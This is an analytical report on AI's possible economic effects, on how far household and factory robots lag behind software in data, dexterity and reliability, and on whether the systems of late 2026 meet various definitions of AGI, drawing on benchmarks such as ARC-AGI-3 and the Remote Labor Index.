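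Epoch AI also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. This is better evidence, but it compares workers rather than tasks. An employer can often give the same task to a graduate or a non-graduate, which makes the two easier to substitute than accounting and roofing. Many skilled workers, such as surgeons, also do physical work.

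For tasks as different as these, a value of σ below 1 seems more plausible. Software can replace some physical work, as when a video call makes a flight unnecessary, but it cannot fix a leaking roof. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5 and a remote share between 34 and 46 per cent, the formula gives an economy roughly 1.8 to 3.4 times its present size. A shortage of machinery could easily reduce the lower figure to 1.5. That would still be an enormous change, though most of it depends on millions of people changing jobs.

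The models also differ on new technology, which could add much more. Epoch AI considers even the tenfold scenario conservative in one respect, because it leaves out the discoveries that AIs doing research would make. Jones and Tonetti include automated research in a second model, which also lets automation spread gradually to other kinds of work. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines can do every task. If 5 per cent of tasks always needed people, unlimited automation of the other 95 per cent would raise output only about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3, again without counting workers who move.

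Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor gives a good example of the optimists' view in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting automation to come sooner and growth therefore to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Bayesian Investor also objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks. They answer that new inventions can count as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This is reasonable for farming, but it may miss cases where people stop needing a task, such as repairing a product that no longer breaks.

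Most economists' forecasts are far lower than any of these scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because they depend on which tasks AI of the early 2020s could help with and how quickly firms would adopt it, while Epoch AI's assume a system that does all remote work.

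Karger and colleagues' own survey is harder to reconcile with the optimists' view. They asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI does most cognitive *and* physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably, with robots that can help in any home or factory. The economists still expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year, half of what Epoch AI's cautious scenario implies for remote work alone. Karger and colleagues had told them that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations could delay its use. The formula includes none of these obstacles. Among the experts surveyed, beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement over long-run growth than beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

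## How far robots lag behind software

The economists in that survey had to imagine robots that can help in any home or factory, because nobody makes such robots. In late 2026, robots do well at a few simple jobs in places set up for them, and much less well in an ordinary kitchen. Software for office work learns in a similar way but has advanced much further.

### Why easy things are hard for machines

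In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and it still holds. In 2025 GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework. A few months later, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots' abilities for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* and found no general-purpose robot that had made a salad.

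Moravec's explanation, like Brooks's argument that intelligence needs a body, started from the long evolution of perception and movement. Evolution made movement automatic, so people don't notice how much skill it takes. Someone holding a wet glass grips it harder when it starts to slip, before thinking about it. They couldn't write down how they did it, but the programmers of Moravec's time needed written instructions.

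This explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard, but it doesn't fully explain why machines still struggle. People also use grammar automatically, and few can state the rules they follow. Language models learned grammar anyway from the trillions of words people have written, but hardly anyone has recorded the physical details of what they do, such as how firmly they hold a glass.

### The shortage of data

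In a 2025 article in Science Robotics, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He used this figure to describe a "100,000-year data gap" between language models and robots.

Figures in *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* give a similar result. Meta trained one of its Llama models on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest collections of robot data held about a million episodes, each a record of what a robot saw and did during one task. Fifteen trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read nonstop at 240 words a minute. A million episodes would last less than a year if they averaged half a minute each.

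The comparison is crude, because a second of video contains far more information than a second of reading, although much of it is repetitive. Robots may therefore need much less than 100,000 years of experience. But they still lack enough data, and companies have responded by recording people. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, or about 114 years. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, collects recordings through a phone app for a dataset called Index. The dataset grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At that rate, Figure would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years of experience.

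Simulation is cheaper and works well for walking and balance. It works less well for handling objects, where small errors in simulating friction or soft materials can ruin a grasp. According to Stanford's review, simulations often miss the unpredictability of real places and favour situations their designers prepared for.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Stanford University recommends a similar mix of AI and proven engineering. A drawback is that working robots mostly produce data about tasks they can already do. For example, a robot that moves parcels all day doesn't collect data on how to make a bed.

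Companies that train general robot models reply that a robot doesn't need to collect all its experience itself. Figure's *Introducing Index* argues that generalization, the ability to cope with new places and objects, is "a data problem". Some good evidence supports this. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a mobile robot with only about 400 hours of training data from robots of that kind. The robot followed instructions 86 per cent of the time when the company also used data from stationary robots in many other homes, and 66 per cent of the time without that data. In other experiments, the company found that its models made better use of video of people after training on enough varied robot data, because they began to represent human and robot movements similarly.

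Figure also measured the effect of more data by training four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Models trained on more data were better at predicting the robot's next movement. Figure could forecast the prediction error of the model trained on the most data almost exactly from the results of models trained on less. More recordings will therefore probably keep improving these predictions, although a model that predicts movements slightly better may not finish many more chores.

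### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks thinks these companies are collecting the wrong data. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that video of hands leaves out touch, which people depend on for most skilled handling. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips fumble when they try to light a match, even though they can see it. Brooks also pointed out that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare the signals, and that nobody has done the same for touch. If he is right, collecting more video won't make robots dexterous.

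One result seems to count partly against him, because it shows that a robot can do some precise tasks with little sense of touch. A robot from Physical Intelligence put a key in a lock and turned it, which the person who set the challenge called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Rivière and Denain add that the robot took about five times as long as a person and had probably trained on the same locks, so the result doesn't show that robots can do such tasks quickly or with unfamiliar objects. A person with numb fingers might also manage slowly with a lock they knew well.

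Some developers have started to add touch sensors. The robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has them in its fingertips, along with cameras in its palms. But the robot also needs examples of what a good grip feels like, which videos of people can't supply.

### From an instruction to a movement

Most of the leading robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and words and produces movements. Designs differ, but if someone asks a humanoid to put a glass on a shelf, the process is roughly this:

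1. The cameras take pictures. The software divides each picture into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction.
2. A large model that has learned from images and text connects the words with the picture, so that it can tell which patches show the glass and which show the shelf. If the job is long, it also divides it into steps.
3. A faster network combines this information with the latest images, the signals from the fingertips and the current position of every joint. It then chooses the next target position for each joint.
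4. A third network turns these targets into commands for the motors and keeps the robot from falling over.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the glass is on the shelf.

Companies divide this work in different ways. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that plans and uses video to detect when each step is complete, while a separate vision-language-action model controls the movement. Figure's Helix 02 has three layers. According to Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02*, the middle layer updates the joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the lowest layer entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 virtual environments at once.

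The network in step 3 usually learns by imitation. People teleoperate the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to predict the operator's next action from the camera images. This can take thousands of demonstrations. Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

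### The need to act in real time

A chatbot can think for a minute before it answers, but a robot carrying a tray has to keep its balance the whole time. The number of commands a robot needs is also a problem. Some early models generated movements as tokens, as if they were words. The trade article *Helix* reports that the upper body of Figure's first Helix robot could move in 35 independent ways and received commands 200 times a second. That is 7,000 numbers a second, far more than a language model normally generates. Figure's *Helix* therefore produces the movements directly, without turning them into tokens.

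The need for speed also limits how much intelligence the robot can use at any moment. The large model in step 2 interprets the scene best, but it is too slow to save a slipping glass, so the fast networks, which are much smaller, have to do it. Two legs also make planning harder. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that a wheeled robot moving a block mainly has to plan positions, because its base is stable. A humanoid also has to plan forces, speeds and accelerations.

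Getting a robot's fingers to handle a glass correctly every time is probably now harder than getting the robot to understand the scene. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon scored 87 per cent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical and spatial problems. Argon also controlled a four-legged robot with an arm as it learned to step on the pedal of a rubbish bin and throw away drink cans. It first built a simulation of the bin and practised there.

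### Rare mistakes and clumsy hands

Mistakes in software are often easy to fix. An AI that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. A robot can also recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a towel, but it can't repair a glass it has broken, and a one-minute delay while cooking can spoil the meal.

Small error rates also add up. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 per cent of them right still makes 100 mistakes. A few serious ones are enough for a hospital to send the robot back. A language model that is right 99 per cent of the time can already be very useful, because someone can check its work before acting on it.

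Robots' hardware also limits them. Rachman and colleagues say that mechanical hands are still far less dexterous than human ones. But teleoperation suggests that hands are only part of the problem. Surgeons already perform delicate operations through robots, so motors and metal instruments can move precisely enough when a skilled person controls them. Those instruments are expensive and each has a narrow purpose, so this doesn't prove that an affordable household hand could do the same. To settle that, researchers would have to compare how well the same household robot performs under its own software and under a person's control.

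### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The most informative recent test of household robots comes from Figure, which published results for its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots were autonomous, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure had trained the robots on all three chores, but in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding. There was no credit for finishing part of a chore. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, lists the results:

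| Chore | What the robot had to do | Successes | Successes without Index data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Arrange two pillows and spread the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

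The last column shows results for robots that learned the chores from the same examples but were not first trained on recordings of people. Everything else was the same, so the recordings must account for nearly all of the improvement. This strongly supports the view that generalization depends on data. The test is also much better evidence than a video of one successful attempt, because Figure counted the failures.

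The test was easier than real life in some ways. Each chore had its own version of the model, so no single version could do all three. Figure also brought the toys, towels and bedding, and rented homes are probably tidier and quieter than homes with children and pets. Before this test, Brooks complained in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear paths and no people. Figure used real homes, so part of that complaint doesn't apply here.

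The robots were also slow. In one of Figure's videos, a robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Rivière and Denain estimated that an earlier Figure robot took about five times as long as a person to fold towels, so a person might fold all four in about a minute.

The tidying result shows how small errors add up. If the robot's success with each toy is independent, a 40 per cent chance of tidying all 14 means that it succeeds with each one about 94 per cent of the time. To finish the room 99 per cent of the time, it would need to succeed with each toy 99.93 per cent of the time, making about 90 times fewer mistakes.

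### Factories, warehouses and laundries

Robots are much more reliable when the task and the place stay the same. In June 2026 the Chinese company AGIBOT livestreamed its robots working in a factory for six days. *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years* (Ang, 2026) reports that they completed more than 64,000 tasks with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, or about six failures. The robots had practised for a month in eight-hour sessions at night. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of AGIBOT, said factories care about success rate, cycle time, stability and cost. The 99.99 per cent figure measures only success rate, and Ang doesn't say how fast the robots were or how much help they had.

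The following table compares these results with older ones that Rivière and Denain collected, mostly from the developers themselves.

| Developer and task | Autonomous | New setting | Amount of testing | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT, factory tasks | not stated | no | 64,000 tasks | 99.99% | not stated |
| DYNA, folding napkins | yes | no | 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of a person's |
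| Amazon, warehouse picking | yes, but calls for help | no, but varied objects | commercial use | over 99% | close to a person's |
| CATL, battery connectors | yes | no | factory use | 99% | equal to a person's |
| Figure, sorting parcels | yes | no | one hour | 95% | 4 times slower |
| Physical Intelligence, folding T-shirts and shorts | yes | not in this test | not stated | 95% | about 5 times slower on simple items |
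| ByteDance, threading shoelaces | yes | no | not stated | 83% | 5 times slower |
| Figure, three household chores | yes | yes, 30 homes | 420 trials | 56% | about 5 times slower on towels |
| Physical Intelligence, keys and other difficult tasks | yes | no | not stated | 52% | 5 times slower with keys |

Comparisons with human speed need some caution. DYNA's robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds. If that is 60 per cent of a person's speed, the person takes about a minute to fold a napkin, which is slow unless the fold is elaborate. Speed also matters less than it seems, because a robot can work through the night, and few people would mind if their laundry took all afternoon while they were out.

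The robots with the highest success rates all repeat simple tasks in a fixed place. Amazon's robot, Vulcan, handles a great variety of objects, from books to bags of sweets, but it works in an area without people and hardly moves. BMW used a Figure robot for ten months in 2025 to place metal parts for welding. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage. It is sensible for a factory to make such changes to suit a robot, but few families would change their homes for one.

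Most robots also still need training for each new job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other companies, which can adapt them by uploading examples of their own tasks (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Robots seem to need less of this extra training than before. One of the company's newer models folded clothes with two industrial arms after being trained on the task only with much smaller robots, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind has also released robot models quickly. In July, Constantin's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) reported that its new model could control a humanoid's whole body but still lagged in dexterity. By November the company had a successor, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as its best yet for dexterity and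 reliability.

### Which tasks remain out of reach

Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks, 11 of which involve handling objects. Of these, only warehouse picking was in full commercial use. Robots could sort parcels, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly reliably in tests. They had serious trouble with another five tasks, including cleaning a whole kitchen and connecting cables inside a computer. For cooking simple meals and assembling IKEA furniture, developers had shown robots doing only parts of the job. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, the robot held the planks and a person put in all the screws.

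Figure's test shows progress since the February 2026 review, but it covered tidying, folding and bed-making, which were already among the household tasks robots did best. Cooking pasta in a stranger's kitchen would be more impressive, because it would require progress where robots were weakest.

Personal care, such as helping an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet, is probably even further away. Brooks wrote in 2026 that nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly and reliably. They combine most of the difficulties of robotics because the robot has to apply force to a soft, moving body, respond immediately, and almost never make a serious mistake.

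Some companies sell robots that are not yet ready to work alone. The Californian company 1X takes orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it when a task is unfamiliar or complicated. This may be a good way to collect data, but the expert's pay adds to the cost of the robot's work.

### What driving shows

Driving is the physical task on which AI has made the most progress. Waymo, a sister company of Google, analysed more than 270 million miles its cars had driven up to June 2026 with no one at the wheel. It found 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than among comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but luck can hardly explain the difference over so many miles.

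In the same month, Waymo stopped driverless rides on freeways across the United States for the second time that year. California had barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Its cars kept driving in cities, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

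These two pieces of news are compatible. A car can have very few crashes and still behave badly in unusual situations, because most miles are ordinary and most bad decisions don't injure anyone. The crash statistics also leave out other failures, such as the hours-long traffic jams that Brooks describes Waymo's cars causing in San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

Waymo's cars also aren't completely autonomous. According to Brooks, customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. The safety record is still as impressive, since nobody steers the cars remotely from moment to moment. But people helped achieve that record, and Waymo has not fully automated a taxi driver's job.

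Waymo's success shows that AI can do physical tasks where a rare mistake could kill someone, but it is much weaker evidence that robots can work with their hands. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact, whereas a kitchen robot has to touch things constantly, with the right force. Rivière and Denain give this as the main reason robots are better at getting around than at handling objects. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but a hand that misses a glass by 10 centimetres can't pick it up. All three navigation tasks in their review, including food delivery and underwater inspection, were already in at least limited commercial use.

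Driving also shows how long the last improvements can take. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars on a Californian highway in 2012. Self-driving cars were still having trouble on highways in 2026.

### Years, reliability or a missing method

Expressing the lag in years requires a common scale for robots and software. The obvious candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. In July 2025, METR found that horizons in software and reasoning were typically between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involved viewing a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

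In Figure's test, the robot succeeded at folding four towels in an unfamiliar home 62 per cent of the time. If a person needs about a minute to do this, the robot's horizon for the chore is probably one or two minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on software was about 12 hours, several hundred times longer. Language models passed the one-minute mark on METR's tasks around the time of GPT-4, in early 2023. By this rough measure, robots in late 2026 are three to four years behind.

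Robots may take much longer to reach software's current level than the three or four years that number suggests. Going from a minute and a half to 12 hours takes about nine doublings, which would take three years at one doubling every four months, but 15 years at the rate METR found for Tesla. Nobody has measured the rate for household chores over a long enough period to know which is closer. The lag also varies by task, with warehouse robots barely behind people and cooking robots still at a very early stage.

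It has become harder to argue that robots lack a method for simple chores. More data took Figure's robots from 8 to 56 per cent with the same design, and AGIBOT reached 99.99 per cent on its factory tasks. A robot that folds towels correctly in most unfamiliar homes already has a method for folding towels. For tasks such as tidying, folding and sorting, the lag is best described as a lack of reliability, especially in new places.

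Brooks may still be right about tasks that depend on touch. Figure's robots handled toys, towels and bedding, which a clumsy grip doesn't damage. Brooks had not seen a robot that could wash a person repeatedly without failing, and Figure's results don't show whether larger datasets of the same kind would produce one.

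## Which definitions the systems of 2026 meet

In September 2026, the same month that Figure's robots failed almost half of their household trials, two executives said they thought AGI had been achieved. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

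Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Journalists supplied different definitions for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, used "generally smarter than humans", while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's "most economically valuable work". Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold",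 which depends on people's opinions as much as on the models' abilities.

Huang had a clear financial interest in the claim. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and his post also mentioned the 400,000 Nvidia chips due to come into use next. TechSpot noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. His interest doesn't make the claim false, but checking it requires choosing a definition of AGI.

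### What Astra's test results show

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and it found that nobody had directly tested Astra for some of the proposed abilities. The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. That evidence is strong for the short version of the game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a character. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

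The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The system gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, had reached 79 per cent with the standard setup.

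The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the 99.9 per cent score is probably the fairer comparison with a person. The lower score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same setup. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, which is good evidence that it learns some new things quickly.

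ARC Prize nevertheless warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking. The games are much more clearly defined than most work, since each has a goal and the program can tell when the player has reached it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by Astra but doubted how robust the ability was. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and the best results where a computer can verify the answer.

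Astra's other results fit that expectation fairly well. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. The OSWorld score is a share of tasks, so by itself it doesn't show whether Astra is better or worse than a typical office worker.

### Freelance projects and famous theorems

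The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, is a more direct test of ordinary remote work. They asked freelancers for projects that clients had already paid for and kept 240, each with the client's instructions, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about eleven and a half hours and cost the client $200. The index leaves out work that required talking to the client or to colleagues.

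An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare their work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

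Astra, the model that prompted the announcements, failed about four out of five of these projects. Fable's score is a large improvement in 13 months, but a company that replaced its freelancers with Fable would still get worse work on most projects. The index isn't a fair sample of remote work, though. It includes a lot of visual and audio design, which lowers the scores because language models have been weak at it. It also leaves out conversations with clients, which probably raises the scores.

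Systems do better on OpenAI's GDPval, where most tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets or slides. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, a much weaker model than Astra, did at least as well as experienced professionals in about 71 per cent of comparisons. A system can therefore match professionals at most tasks of one kind and fail at most projects of another, even though people do both from home.

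The same companies' systems have also solved long-standing mathematical problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but in October an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements.

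Almost no one could match these results, yet a system that can do the hardest work may still fail at easier work. This is probably partly because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try many approaches and discard the failures, but no program can check whether a client will like an animation.

Definitions of AGI usually describe a single system, so it also matters whether one system did all of this. The AGI Society notes that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra, which formalised and verified the result. Combining one model's proofs with another's office skills can make it look as if a definition has been met even if no single system meets it.

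### The Marcus-Brundage test

Marcus answered Huang within hours. He objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also referred to a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

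1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
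8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check.

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. On financial grounds alone, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning.

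Tasks 7 to 9 make the test much harder than "eight out of ten" suggests. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still fail unless it could also do work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a fair criticism of the ten tasks as a definition of human-level AI, since hardly any human could pass. Forrester adds that Marcus had already helped to develop another definition, the one with a score out of 100. But that definition doesn't support Huang either, because nobody has shown that Astra would score 100.

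The systems of 2026 are closest on tasks 4 and 10. For task 4, ARC-AGI-3 is similar to learning a new video game, although commercial games are far more complicated. For task 10, the Riemann proof came as millions of lines of computer-checked proof. Task 9 depends on whether the judges accept mathematics as science and a proof as "paradigm-shifting". The evidence is weakest for the books and screenplays. The bet seems to allow different systems to do different tasks, whereas Marcus's own prediction, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, was that no single system would do more than four of the ten by the end of 2025.

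None of the ten tasks is physical. When Marcus offered Elon Musk a similar bet in 2022, one of the five tasks was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If Marcus had kept that task, Brundage would have needed eight successes from a list that included one task far beyond what robots could do.

### The verdicts, from weakest to strongest

The table applies the main definitions to the best systems of late 2026. It ranks the definitions only roughly by strictness, because a definition can be strict about breadth but lenient about quality.

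| Definition | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ability at any level | Met | Language models do many tasks that nobody trained them for | None |
| "Emerging AGI" in Google DeepMind's grid | Met | ChatGPT qualified in 2023 | None |
| Turing's five-minute game | Met | Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time | Longer games with expert judges |
| "Competent AGI" with a pass mark just over half | Probably met | GDPval and ARC-AGI-3 | A fair sample of all cognitive tasks |
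| Charter, cognitive work only | Undecided | About 71% on GDPval, but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | A test weighted by what employers pay |
| "Competent AGI" with a pass mark near 100% | Not met | Remote Labor Index | How far below the pass mark systems are |
| 100 points on ten mental abilities | Probably not met | GPT-5 had 57 points, and none for storing memories | Scores for the models of late 2026 |
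| Drop-in remote worker | Not met | Remote Labor Index | Trials that last for months under a real manager |
| Eight Marcus-Brundage tasks | Not shown | No evidence of prize-worthy books or screenplays | The panel's decision |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Not met | Supreme in mathematics, but below ordinary freelancers on most projects | Comparisons with top experts in most fields |
| Charter, all work | Not met | Too little physical work, and gaps in remote work | A count of what employers pay for each task |
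| Metaculus criteria | Not met | No demonstration of the model car | A rigorous two-hour Turing test |
| Coffee test | Not met | Robots still do only parts of cooking a simple meal | Trials in unfamiliar kitchens |
| Full employment test | Not met | Robots can't do most manual jobs | The share of jobs AI can do acceptably |

"Competent AGI" gets two verdicts because Morris and colleagues worded its threshold unclearly. Today's systems probably meet it under the looser reading. Todd notes that a 2025 update of their paper still put the systems of that time only at the Emerging level, but much stronger models have come out since.

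Forrester used a lower standard when it concluded that Astra is AGI. It based this on Astra meeting the first of four stages that the company defined in August 2025, at which a system works "within a specific domain under close supervision". That seems to fall short of general intelligence, and it directly contradicts the Charter's "highly autonomous". To its credit, Forrester published the criteria a year before applying them, which Brockman and Huang did not do.

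The score out of 100 depends on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model write notes to itself "just goes unreasonably far", and that it doesn't matter how memory works as long as the system learns and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such methods workarounds that can hide a missing ability. Under a task-based definition, Brockman is right, because an employer cares whether a colleague knows what was decided last month, even if the colleague had to look it up. But if the notes worked well enough, we would expect fewer failures on long projects.

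The systems of 2026 fall well short of the Charter's definition if physical work counts. Jobs that people can do from home earn 46 per cent of US wages. Even on the generous assumption that remote tasks account for 30 per cent of the pay in all other jobs, remote work would be worth about 62 per cent of wages. If AI matched people on 71 per cent of that work, as GPT-5.2 did on GDPval, it would cover 44 per cent of the total, which is less than half. At the Remote Labor Index's rate of 41.3 per cent, it would cover about 26 per cent. Both benchmark scores count ties as successes, although the Charter requires AI to "outperform" people.

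### Where people disagree about facts and where about words

The argument began before Astra. Early in 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball called Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less an AGI, and argued that it at least met the Charter's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra wrote that Opus 4.5, for example, couldn't run a profitable vending machine, because AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at using long-term memory flexibly. Agents could therefore beat experts at single tasks and still fail at long, open-ended projects.

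Ball's second claim is about facts, because the Charter supplies a definition that both sides can apply. They might still read "most" differently, but better measurements would bring them closer together. The first claim is mainly about the word "AGI", and Cotra didn't much mind losing that argument. The term is so vague that anyone can apply it to current AI.

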